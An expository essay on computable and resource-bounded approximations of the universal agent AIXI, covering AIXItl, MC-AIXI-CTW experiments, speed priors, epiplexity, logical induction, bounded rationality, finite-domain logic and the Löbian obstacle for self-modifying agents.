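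The proof search brings formal logic into a theory that had done without it. Hutter wrote in 2012 that logic and deduction "play no fundamental role" in universal AI, and he used this to answer the claim that Gödel's theorem shows human minds are not computers. That is true of AIXI, but AIXItl needs a formal language, axioms, rules of inference and a description of Turing machines in that language. It also depends on its axioms being sound, because if they allowed a false proof about even one program that overstates its own value, that program could be selected in every cycle. So the first computable version of the ideal replaces the halting problem with a search through proofs. The search always ends, because the proofs have a maximum length, but it can miss good programs because, as Gödel showed, some true statements can't be proved within a given formal system.

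In the final construction of AIXItl, l limits the length of the competing policies. Their claims must not exceed a value that still depends on environment programs of every length. AIXItl is often described as treating environments with programs longer than l as impossible, but that describes the cut-down prior, which Hutter rejected. *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions a dispute about how much this treatment hurts AIXItl. The post's own objection, which does not depend on how one reads l, is that even a working AIXItl would not be an ideal agent, because it could fail once it became part of the world it acts on.

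### Katayama's variant without a length limit

Susumu Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, avoids fixed limits on program length and identifies three obstacles to computing AIXI: programs may run forever, the sum over programs has infinitely many terms, and the agent has to compare real numbers that have infinitely many digits.

He removes the first obstacle by switching to a language, such as a typed lambda calculus, whose grammar and type rules guarantee that every valid program stops. Such a language cannot express every program that a Turing machine can run, but it can simulate any Turing machine up to any time limit. The guarantee applies to each cycle separately, so an environment can still run one step of a Turing machine per cycle and store the tape in between. Over many cycles, it can therefore simulate machines that never stop.

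An agent may not need to compute the whole infinite sum to choose an action, because long programs have little weight. Suppose it has added up the programs up to some length, and two actions have values of 0.62 and 0.55 so far. If the remaining programs can add at most 0.05 to either value, the second action can reach no more than 0.60, so the agent can choose the first without running the infinitely many programs that remain. Katayama's agent uses lazy evaluation, which postpones each calculation until its result is needed, so it considers longer programs only when the shorter ones don't settle the choice.

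For this to work, the digits the agent has already computed must never change. Ordinary binary cannot guarantee this. Adding 1/3 (0.010101...) and 1/6 (0.001010...) gives 0.0111..., but however many digits the agent has seen, a later carry could still turn the result into 0.1000.... Katayama therefore also allows −1 as a digit, so the agent can write a 1 early and subtract a little later if necessary.

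The remaining problem is ties between actions of equal value, which also helped keep exact AIXI from being limit-computable. Katayama lowers each program's weight by a tiny random fraction that can be as small as one part in 2^64. The probability that two actions have exactly equal values is then zero, so the agent reaches a decision with probability 1.

This partly supports Hibbard, since it confirms that the problem comes from programs that may never halt, and that a computable agent can keep AIXI's mixture over an infinite list of programs. But it also shows that fixed memory is unnecessary, because guaranteed halting is enough.

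Katayama says his agent is more powerful than AIXItl, partly because he takes l and t to be limits on environment programs. The claim is hard to assess against Hutter's actual construction, because Katayama proves that his agent can compute its choices, not that it earns more reward, and he gives no bound on how long a choice takes. He accepts that the agent must simulate its environment many times in each cycle. If it had a deadline, the agent would choose at random among the actions that still look equally good on the digits computed so far.

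### MC-AIXI-CTW and its experiments

AIXItl and Katayama's agent are proofs of computability, and neither is a design anyone could use. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) describe an agent they built that ran on an ordinary workstation. They use AIXI as a standard of optimal behaviour to guide the design, but replace both of its uncomputable parts, the mixture over programs and the search through all possible futures.

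Their agent uses context trees in place of programs. A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits of the history. A very small tree might keep two sets of counts, one for the bits that followed a 1 and another for those that followed a 0. If nine of the ten bits that followed a 1 were also 1s, then after a 1 the tree gives a probability of (9 + 0.5) / (10 + 1), or about 0.86, that the next bit is 1. Larger trees use more of the preceding bits and keep more counts.

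The agent doesn't know in advance which tree is right, so it averages over all trees up to a maximum depth, giving smaller trees more weight. There are 26 trees of depth 3 or less, and about 4 × 10^90 of depth 9 or less. The agent can still compute the average exactly, using context tree weighting (the CTW in the name). This method stores all the trees in one large tree, where each branching point combines its own counts with the results from the two branches below it. A new bit affects only the branching points on one path, so the work grows with the depth rather than the number of trees.

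To plan, the agent samples possible futures from this model and estimates each action's value from the rewards in the samples (the "Monte-Carlo" part). It tries promising actions more often, without abandoning the others completely. With enough samples, the estimates approach the values that a full search to the same depth would give.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent in nine small domains without telling it the rules. In Tiger, for example, the agent must work out which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides gold, and it can accept a penalty to listen for a hint that is right 85 per cent of the time. In Kuhn poker, it plays with a deck of three cards. The table gives the results for eight of the domains, after training and with exploration switched off. The column for memory in cycles gives the depth of the trees divided by the number of bits in one cycle.

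| Domain | Memory in bits | Memory in cycles | Cycles of training | Planning time per cycle | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 32 | 10.7 | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 96 | 8.7 | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 96 | 8.7 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 96 | 7.4 | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 96 | 24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
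| Noughts and crosses | 64 | 2.6 | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 5.3 | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 42 | 5.3 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

Veness and colleagues describe these results as optimal or near-optimal. In Kuhn poker, the opponent played an equilibrium strategy, so the agent could average at most 1/18 per round, or about 0.056. The agent matched or beat two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every comparison the researchers made.

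Most of these domains tested learning more than planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced the planner with a much simpler one, which compares only the possible next actions and picks all later actions at random, the scores hardly changed in most domains. The exception was Extended Tiger, where the score fell from 3.97 to −0.97. To do well there, the agent has to plan several steps ahead, because it must listen while sitting down, then stand up, and only then open a door.

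The ninth domain was a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only the walls around it and a few hints about food and ghosts. The game has about 10^60 underlying states. Each cycle takes 26 bits, so a 96-bit memory covers fewer than four cycles. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with nothing in view.

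The first agent built from AIXI uses a far smaller class of models than Hibbard's. Its models are trees rather than programs, with a fixed memory of at most 96 bits of recent history. Katayama objects that such trees are tables and so cannot generalise. Veness and colleagues admit that the agent could not cope with real images or sound. They also had to make it explore at random, because it could not plan far enough ahead to work out when exploring would help.

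Hutter seems to have been too optimistic in 2012 when he called this work a "practical breakthrough" and thought it answered the complaint that universal AI is only a theory. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues conceded that universal AI has not been the main force behind modern AI and that practical, scalable algorithms remain elusive.

Since then, researchers have mostly tried to connect the theory with large neural networks. Genewein and colleagues cite work by Catt and others from 2023, and by Kim and Lee from 2026, as evidence that an agent's predictor could do most of what AIXI does. They also cite a 2024 paper by Grau-Moya and others on training a large network to predict sequences. Such training penalizes the network more the less probability it gave to what came next. With a large enough network and varied enough data, its predictions could in principle approach those of AIXI's mixture.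 On this view, a language model trained on internet text already roughly approximates universal prediction, but planning would have to be added. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. The arguments support the claim that AIXI can explain a method after engineers have found it, which is weaker than the claim that AIXI helps them find one.

### Hibbard's reply

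Hibbard does not dispute that an ideal can be useful, but he objects that an ideal no agent can compute adds difficulties that come from the ideal rather than from the world. One of these is the halting problem, to which he traces the uncomputability of universal AI.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge another problem, which is that AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable. It therefore cannot represent an environment that contains another AIXI, or represent itself as part of the world. They cite a 2025 extension of the theory, by Meulemans and others, that lets an agent reason about other universal agents. But under the assumption Genewein and colleagues make about physics, every agent that can exist is computable, so it already belongs to the class AIXI considers. The extension may still be valuable as a theory of agents that reason about agents like themselves.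 But insofar as it deals with agents no one could build, it is the kind of work Hibbard wants researchers to avoid.

Hibbard's reply is much weaker on the amount of computation required. AIXItl and his own search for the most likely model are both finite, but no real computer could run either except on very short programs and histories.

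## The case for building limits on time and memory into rationality itself

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long sequence of bits that looks random. One common design uses the seed as a key to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and outputs the results. With a seed of 256 bits, such a program needs little code and even less memory, and all its loops can run a preset number of times, so it belongs to Hibbard's class of finite programs.

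Suppose an agent watches the generator's output without knowing the seed, and the generator, seed included, is 3,000 bits longer than a program that tosses a fair coin. Each new bit halves the probability that the coin program assigns to the output so far, while the probability the generator assigns to it stays at 1. The generator therefore becomes the most likely model after about 3,000 bits, or 375 characters of text, and from then on Hibbard's agent would predict every bit correctly.

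A real agent could not find the seed. If the generator is well designed, nobody knows a much faster method than trying the candidates, and there are 2^256 of them, or about 10^77. A computer that tried 10^18 seeds per second would need about 4 × 10^51 years. The universe as a whole has had enough time, since Omohundro's figure of 10^122 operations since the big bang allows about 10^45 operations per seed. A limit based on the universe's capacity therefore does not help an agent that runs on a computer. A tighter limit on the environment's memory would not help either, because the generator needs so little. The agent is short of time, and Hibbard's definition does not limit how long its exhaustive search may take.

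Now the agent chooses in each cycle between a sure reward of 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if the next bit is a 1 and nothing otherwise. An agent that knows the seed bets only when a 1 is coming and averages 0.8. An agent that cannot find the seed averages 0.5 if it always bets and 0.6 if it never does, so it should never bet. By the standard of AIXI or Hibbard's agent, that choice is a mistake in about half of the cycles. Some researchers conclude that the standard is wrong and that a definition of rational behaviour has to include the agent's own resources.

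### The best program for a given machine

In his 1995 dissertation on a reasoning system, Pei Wang made limited resources essential to his definition of intelligence, as Hibbard notes. Under this definition, an agent with unlimited computing power does not count as intelligent, so it is not the ideal that real systems approximate.

Russell and Subramanian worked out a mathematical version in the same year, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They start by distinguishing computable rules for acting from feasible ones. A rule is computable if some program eventually returns the right action, but it is feasible on a given machine only if a program on that machine returns the action at the right moment. A chess program that searches every line to the end will eventually find the best move, but it may take 10^50 times too long and so lose on time.

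One might instead ask the agent to think for the right amount of time before each decision. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a standard of this kind, which takes the cost of deliberation into account. Russell and Subramanian object that working out which computations are worth doing is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem. They therefore look for the best program rather than the best action or the best deliberation. For a machine M and a set of environments E with known probabilities, the bounded-optimal program is

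l_opt = the program l with the largest V(l, M, E), among all programs that M can run.

V is the expected utility of what happens when machine M runs program l in these environments. Slow thinking lowers V because the world keeps changing while the machine computes. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of the programs must have the best expected results in tournament chess against human grandmasters. Some program can therefore always meet the standard, which is not true of AIXI's standard. AIXItl also limits computation time and program length, but it does so to approximate an ideal without those limits.

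Their main example is a machine that sorts letters and must read each address before the next letter arrives. In a simplified case, it has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the machine should use the second procedure, and if it always arrives after 10, the third. If the letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the third procedure still gives the best answers, but it finishes in time in only 30 per cent of cases and earns 0.21 on average. The second finishes in time in half of cases and earns 0.25. Running the first procedure and then the second also earns 0.25, and no sequence does better.

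For the generator, bounded optimality gives the sensible answer if E contains all 2^256 seeds with equal probability. No program of realistic size can store more than a tiny fraction of the seeds or search through the rest, so the best program takes the sure 0.6. But if E contains only one environment, with one fixed seed, the best program is a short, fast one that already contains this seed, and it averages 0.8. The definition doesn't count the computation needed to find the program, and so moves the search from the agent to its designer. Russell and Subramanian expect learning to play a large part in finding such programs, which raises the question of how the theory should account for a learner's own limits.

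### Priors that penalise slow programs

One answer is to change the prior so that programs lose weight for running slowly as well as for being long. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a speed prior in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, were the first to prove how well priors of this kind predict and how long it takes to compute them. They studied the prediction of bit sequences, leaving actions aside. They also introduced a variant, which gives a string x the weight

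S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Doubling the running time costs a program as much as one extra bit of length. Take a program of 100 bits that needs 2^20 steps and another of 110 bits that needs 2^5. Their weights are 2^-120 and 2^-115, so the longer program counts for 32 times as much, whereas under AIXI's prior the shorter one would count for 1,024 times as much. Schmidhuber's original prior, S_Fast, is the same up to a constant factor, except that it uses 2^-2|p| and so penalises length twice as heavily.

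Unlike Solomonoff's prior, both speed priors are computable to any desired accuracy, because very slow programs can contribute little. Under S_Kt, for instance, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. The table gives the main results. A computation takes polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length n, such as n^3, plus constants.

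| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a fixed sequence that a program can print in polynomial time | Grow like log n | Grow like log n |
| Extra loss on random sequences whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time | No useful bound known | At most on the order of √(n log n) |
| Time to compute, for any string of n bits | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time to compute, along a sequence that a program can print in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential |

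The second row compares the prior with a predictor that uses the true probabilities. If this predictor has a loss of L after n bits, the loss of S_Kt is at most 2D + 2√(LD) higher, where D grows like log n.

No program can compute either prior in polynomial time for arbitrary strings, even approximately. The proof adapts the one for Solomonoff's prior. If a program could compute the speed prior in polynomial time, another could use it to generate, also in polynomial time, a sequence that the prior always predicts wrongly. This is a contradiction, because the prior should make only about log n errors on that sequence. As Filan and colleagues remark, a prior that successfully predicts every sequence in a class like this cannot itself belong to the class. A learner therefore has to be slower than some of the environments it can learn, whatever limits are set.

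A speed prior doesn't treat the generator's output as noise either, because it counts the time it takes to run a program but not the time it takes to find it. The generator is fast once it has its seed. If it takes 1,000 times as many steps as a program that copies random bits from its input, the penalty is equivalent to about ten bits of length, so S_Kt favours the generator after about 3,010 bits of output instead of 3,000.

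That penalty returns when someone tries to compute the prior. In phase i, the method behind S_Fast runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so shorter programs start earlier and get more time. A program that contains a 256-bit seed can't start before phase 256, and by then the method has taken more than 2^256 steps. The table's "polynomial" entry for S_Fast is correct because the generator's length doesn't grow with n. But the bound in the proof contains a constant factor of 2^(2|p|), which is at least 2^512 here, or about 10^154, far more than Omohundro's count for the whole universe.

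Filan and colleagues compare the speed priors with Vladimir Vovk's older approach, which fixes in advance how long a program may run and how much of its text it may read. For suitable limits, a predictor that itself runs in polynomial time can learn every source of data within them. But the choice of limits is arbitrary, and the predictor may fail on a source that needs slightly more time than they allow.

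Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents for AI alignment, wants a prior that covers a rich class of environments, as AIXI's does, but still lets an agent learn and plan with realistic resources. She calls this a frugal universal prior. In her view, simply adding time limits to programs, as the speed prior does, usually gives agents that are computable but still far too slow. Priors over environments with few states allow fast learning, but any detailed model of the world needs a huge number of states.

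She therefore looks for languages that build environments out of parts. In one candidate, a description can combine parts that do not interact and arrange processes on different time scales, and the time needed to compute the best policy grows only polynomially with the length of the description. Another candidate, a logic that combines reasoning with uncertainty about probabilities, did not yet have a complete definition when she set out the programme in 2023, and the prior was still an open problem. She also thought it plausible that deep learning already uses something like a frugal prior, in which case a theory of neural networks might be used to identify it.

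### What counts as noise for a bounded observer

The generator's output has a short description and is still useless to an observer who cannot find the seed. Standard measures of information cannot express this, because they place no limit on the observer's computing time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define two quantities that can. They start with programs that model strings of n bits and must do two things within a time limit T(n): draw random samples, and report the probability of any given string. For a random source of data X, the best model P* is the program P that minimises

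|P| + the expected value of log2(1 / P(X)).

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's probabilities. For the best model, the first term, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure an observer with this time limit can extract, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what the observer has to treat as random.

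Let X be a million bits from the generator, run on a random seed. With no time limit, the best model of X would be the generator with an unknown seed. Only the 256 bits of the seed would then count as random, and the program would determine the rest. Sampling from this model is fast, because it only requires choosing a seed and running the generator. But computing the probability of a given string requires finding which seeds produce it, and that takes longer than the time limit allows. A program that contains one particular seed would be fast enough, but it fits only one of the 2^256 possible outputs. The best remaining model is the coin program, which gives X a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity.

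Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this. If no polynomial-time test can tell a generator's output from true random bits with more than a negligible advantage ε, then n bits of output have time-bounded entropy of more than n − 2 − nε and epiplexity of at most a constant plus nε. The result assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

Finzi and colleagues' clearest experiment uses data from cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that hold a 0 or a 1, with a rule that sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule. Finzi and colleagues took random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They estimated the entropy from the errors that remained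 after training, and the epiplexity from the information the models learned during training.

The experiment compared three rules. Rule 15 makes simple repeating patterns, which the models soon predicted almost perfectly, so the data had low entropy and low epiplexity. Rule 30 makes patterns that look chaotic. The models made no progress on these, so the data had the highest possible entropy and no epiplexity. Rule 54 mixes order and disorder. The models kept improving slowly as they got more computing power, and the data had moderate entropy and high epiplexity. The three programs that made the data have almost the same length and running time, so neither length nor running time predicts how much a model can learn from the data.

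The result for rule 30 shows what was random for neural networks trained in a particular way. Finzi and colleagues searched only among such networks, because nobody can search all programs. The definition, however, allows every program within the time limit, and an ordinary program can apply any of these rules 48 times to 64 cells in about 3,000 table lookups. Under the definition, the final row would therefore contain no randomness for an observer with time for that many lookups. Another of their experiments supports the view that what counts as noise depends on the observer's method as well as its time. Models that worked through the intermediate rows of rule 54 did worse on small budgets, but above a certain budget they did better and the epiplexity suddenly dropped, probably because they had learned the simple rule.

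### Learning without logical omniscience

Bayesian theories of rational choice assume that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. An agent that knows the generator's code and seed would therefore know the bit at position 10^100 of its output without computing it. Two theories drop this assumption and state what a reasoner with limited time should achieve.

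Scott Garrabrant and others published the first, called logical induction, in 2016. They picture a market in which each sentence, such as "bit 5,000 is a 1", has a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The share's price is the probability that the reasoner assigns to the sentence. Every day, a separate process adds newly proved sentences, and possibly observations, to a list, and the reasoner sets new prices. Traders are programs that look at the prices and decide what to buy and sell, in time that grows at most polynomially with the number of days so far. The reasoner meets the criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

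Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing the generator's bits at 0.6. A trader who sells one share for each bit gains 0.1 per share on average, because half of the bits are 1s. To stop such traders, the price has to approach 0.5, unless some trader can predict the bits. Garrabrant and his co-authors describe an algorithm that meets the criterion and prove that its probabilities converge to limits that are consistent with one another. The theorems give little indication of how soon this happens. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists this as a gap in the theory, which gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

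Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to decisions. Their agent faces an endless series of choices. In each round, it picks one option, states how much reward it expects, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which can be any programs that run within a given time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent is boundedly rational if it meets two conditions:

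1. It does not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
2. It has grounds for rejecting hypotheses. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. Add up the reward minus the promise over all the tests so far. In the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, this total must fall without limit.

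In the betting example, one hypothesis always recommends the sure 0.6 and promises a reward of 0.6. The reward always matches the promise, so the hypothesis's total stays at zero, and the agent may reject it only finitely often. The agent must therefore estimate at least 0.6 from some round on. Because it is not allowed to overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.6 on average. If it cannot predict the bits, it can do this only by refusing the bet in almost every round.

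If the sure reward drops to 0.4, a hypothesis that always bets and promises 0.49 will earn about 0.5 per test. Its total then rises by about 0.01 each time, so the agent has to raise its estimate to at least 0.49. The same holds for a promise of 0.499 or 0.4999, so the agent has to learn to bet in almost every round. It learns to treat the bits as a fair coin without being told to, because it has no better way of earning reward.

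The theory also covers some choices for which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that always maximises reward would know which option it was about to choose, and would then have a reason to choose the other. A boundedly rational agent learns from experience that the first option gives 0.5 and that the second gives 0 whenever the agent chooses it, so it settles on the first.

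Oesterheld and colleagues show that agents with limited computing power can satisfy their criterion. But unlike AIXI, which plans ahead, these agents learn to maximise only the reward of the current round and ignore how their choices will affect later ones.

### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Anyone who shares Hibbard's dislike of infinite sets can object that these theories still rely on infinity, in the form of an endless series of rounds. The criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues constrains the agent only in the limit, so an agent could satisfy it even after choosing at random for its first 10^130 rounds, which is more than the number of operations in the history of the universe by Omohundro's count.

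In the generator example, the hypotheses include a program that already contains the right seed, recommends the bet only before a 1, and always keeps its promises. An agent that has to test every such hypothesis fairly must therefore end up earning 0.8 on average, so it must find the seed. Logical induction has the same consequence, because a trader with the right seed could make unlimited profits from a price that stayed near 0.5. With a fixed seed, both criteria therefore allow an agent to treat the output as noise only for a while, and neither specifies how long. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this problem in their own example, where the agent bets in round t on the binary digit of π at position 2^t. The work needed for the next digit seems to double each round, so no fixed program can keep up. The generator would behave the same way only if its seed kept getting longer.

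Oesterheld and colleagues reply that nothing better is possible in general. They say there can be no theory of how best to use ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem, or of what odds to accept on a single unproved conjecture. The example of the fixed seed suggests why. For a single question with a definite answer, the best program just prints the right answer, which takes almost no time. Advice about limited computing makes sense only for a range of problems, or for an agent that can learn from a long series of them.

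Russell and Subramanian defend such limits by analogy with the study of algorithms. Computer scientists care whether the time to sort n items grows like n log n or n^2, but they ignore constant factors so that their results hold on any machine. Similarly, Russell and Subramanian call a program asymptotically bounded-optimal if, in all sufficiently complex environments, its worst-case performance is at least as good as any other program's when it runs on a machine k times faster than the other program's. They admit that this is of little use if k is enormous.

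In one of their results, k is only 4. Suppose an agent doesn't know its deadline, but has a best program for each of the deadlines 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. It can run these programs one after another and use the latest answer it has when time runs out. On a machine four times as fast, it will always have finished a program designed for at least the time that has passed. After 3 seconds, for example, the faster machine has done 12 seconds' worth of work. It has finished the programs for 1, 2 and 4 seconds, which take 7 in total, and the last of these was designed for more than 3 seconds. A machine four times as fast is a modest requirement for handling an unknown deadline. The bound for the speed prior ignores constants in the same way, but its factor of 2^512 makes the guarantee worthless in practice.

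Bounded optimality and epiplexity do not need an asymptotic limit, because both are defined for a fixed machine or a fixed amount of time. Russell and Subramanian also prove a guarantee for learning from a finite number of examples, in environments that start afresh after each decision. If every procedure the agent learns is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and every estimate of a procedure's quality is within 0.01 of the truth, the program built from them is within 0.04 of the bounded optimum. But the theorem assumes a learning algorithm that can find such procedures. If the candidates include every program long enough to hold the generator and its seed, and the generator is secure, no practical algorithm can do this.

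## Does a finite world remove undecidability and the Löbian obstacle?

Hibbard correctly claims that a limit on memory makes the halting problem decidable, and that a limit on the size of the world gives agents a logic that is decidable, consistent and complete. How much this helps an agent depends on how long the decision procedures take to run and on exactly what the limit covers.

### Halting with limited memory

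A deterministic program with n bits of memory has 2^n possible configurations, where memory includes everything that can change while the program runs, including its current place in the code. If the program is still running after 2^n steps, it must have been in some configuration twice. Each configuration determines everything that follows, so the program will loop forever. We can therefore decide whether it stops by running it for 2^n steps.

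For n = 300, that is about 2 × 10^90 steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need about 6 × 10^64 years. By Lloyd's estimate, the universe could have performed at most about 10^120 operations in its history. That would be enough for programs with up to 398 bits of memory, or about 50 characters of text, while an ordinary laptop has more than 10^10 bits.

The method also solves a narrower problem than Turing's. Suppose a program tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. With unlimited memory, it stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and nobody knows whether it is. With 300 bits, the program cannot count past 2^300, so if it never stops, we learn only that there is no counterexample in that range. Hibbard can reply that an agent in a finite universe never needs to know about larger numbers.

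Turing's argument also applies to programs with limited memory. Suppose a checker H correctly decides, for every program that needs at most n bits of memory, whether it stops. Turing's program D, which does the opposite of what H predicts, needs a few more bits than H. If D needed at most n bits, H would have to be right about D, which is impossible. So H needs almost n bits or more. Checking every program that the world might run therefore takes at least about as much memory as the world has. An agent has less memory than the world it lives in, so it cannot check them all.

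### A limit for each program or one limit for all

Hibbard's agent learns by comparing programs that each have their own memory limit, and these limits have no maximum. Hibbard's 2014 paper says that the logic is decidable "for a given finite limit on environment size", which means one limit for all environments, so a separate limit for each program is not enough.

The halting problem is decidable here even without the common limit, because a checker can read each program's memory size from its text. But some questions about the class as a whole are decidable only with that limit. Let M be any Turing machine, and let E_n be an environment that runs M for n steps, with enough tape for those steps, and then gives a reward if M has stopped. Every E_n obeys Hibbard's rules on arrays and loops, and his prior gives each of them some weight. Running any particular E_n shows whether it gives the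 reward. But deciding whether at least one of them does means deciding whether M ever stops, which no program can do for every M.

Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. A structure is a set of objects with relations and functions defined on them, and first-order logic is the standard formal language for describing structures, with "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some". For any Turing machine M, one can write a statement that describes a complete run of M as a grid, in which each row shows the tape at one step and the last row shows M stopping. Some finite structure fits this description if and only if M stops. The statement's negation is therefore true in all finite structures if and only if M runs for ever, so a program that could decide truth in all finite structures could also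 solve the halting problem.

Leaving out infinite structures even makes it harder to list the statements that are true in every structure. If a statement is true in all structures, finite and infinite, it has a proof, and a program can find that proof by listing all proofs. No proof system does the same for statements true in all finite structures. A program can find any statement that fails in some finite structure by trying larger and larger structures until it meets a counterexample. If another program could list the statements true in all finite structures, the two together would decide whether any given statement is one of them, which Trakhtenbrot proved impossible.

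None of this affects Hibbard's proof that his agent can compute the most likely model, because the proof deals with one history at a time. It does affect attempts to prove that an agent is safe in every finite environment, since there may be no way to decide whether that is true. A common limit of 10^124 bits removes the problem in principle, but the limit then becomes an axiom of the agent's logic, and a proof that relies on it guarantees nothing if the limit is wrong. Any larger finite limit would also make the logic decidable, but different limits give different theories. An environment of 10^125 bits can exist under some limits but not under others.

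### Checking every case

Hibbard illustrates his logic with a domain of three objects, 0, 1 and 2. To add or multiply them, one calculates as usual and takes the remainder after division by 3, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 × 2 = 1. Consider the statement that every object except 0 can be multiplied by something to give 1:

for all x: x = 0, or there is a y such that x × y = 1.

"All" and "some" are called quantifiers, and a finite domain lets us eliminate them. "There is a y such that x × y = 1" becomes

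x × 0 = 1, or x × 1 = 1, or x × 2 = 1.

"For all x" then becomes three copies of the statement, joined by "and":

- For x = 0, the statement holds because x = 0.
- For x = 1, it holds because 1 × 1 = 1.
- For x = 2, it holds because 2 × 2 = 1.

The statement is therefore true. The same method shows that no x satisfies x × x = 2, because the three squares are 0, 1 and 1. Every statement about this domain is either true or false and never both, so the theory is decidable, complete and consistent.

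In this domain, 2 + 1 = 0, which breaks Peano's axiom that adding 1 never gives 0. Every finite domain breaks either this axiom or the one that adding 1 to different numbers gives different results. If we start at 0 and keep adding 1, we must eventually return to a number we have already reached. If that number is 0, the first axiom is broken, and if it is any other number, we have reached it from two different numbers, which breaks the second. A theory with a finite domain therefore cannot include Peano arithmetic, and Gödel's theorems as usually stated do not apply to it.

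With m objects and k quantifiers, the method has to check up to m^k cases. The example above had 3^2 = 9. Ten quantifiers over three objects give 59,049 cases, and two quantifiers over the states of a 300-bit memory give 2^600, or about 4 × 10^180. The difficulty is time rather than memory, since a program can check one case at a time and needs only about 600 bits to keep track of the current one. Hibbard acknowledges this and hopes that equations and procedures will provide short cuts. They often do, but even for a domain of two objects, no known method avoids exponential growth in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

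To show that a theory of agents can have a finite domain, Hibbard counts the objects it would have to cover, starting with the largest possible number of states of the universe, S = 2^(10^124). His count contains two errors. He divides a trillion years by 10^-43 seconds and gets 5 × 10^61 time steps, but the answer is about 3 × 10^62. He also counts the possible environments as the ways to fill in a table of probabilities, and gets S^(S^3). The table has a row for each pair of state and action and a column for each pair of next state and observation, so it has S^4 entries, and the count should be S^(S^4). His own small example, with two states, two actions and two observations, has 16 entries, which is 2^4 rather than 2^3. The corrected numbers are still finite, so his conclusion stands.

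These numbers are so large that no agent inside the universe could carry out the general decision procedure for Hibbard's logic, which makes the logic as much an ideal as AIXI is. Hibbard defines a policy as a table with an action for every possible history. Almost all such tables are far too large to fit in the universe, so a statement about all policies is mostly about things that could not exist. Hibbard also suggests counting only programs that fit in the universe's memory. There are at most about S of these, but a single quantifier still gives 2^(10^124) cases.

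### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that can build a better version of itself has to decide whether to trust the new version. LessWrong's *tiling agents* says that an agent tiles itself when it creates similar or slightly better agents, which then do the same. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that take an action only if they can prove that it achieves their goal.

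The reason for demanding proof is that small risks add up over many changes. If each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a million changes have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. Testing cannot easily exclude such small risks. A proof doesn't add a new risk at each step if its axioms are true. Yudkowsky thinks proofs especially suit the early stages of self-modification, because these happen inside a computer chip, which is highly predictable.

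Suppose an agent considers building a successor with the same goal and the same axioms but a faster search for proofs. It cannot predict what the successor will do, so it tries a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action achieves the goal.
2. Whatever these axioms prove is true.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will achieve the goal.

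The Löbian obstacle is that the agent cannot prove step 2. By Löb's theorem, its axioms prove "if there is a proof that action b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal" only if they already prove that b achieves the goal. So the agent would have to prove in advance that each of the successor's possible actions achieves the goal, which the general argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

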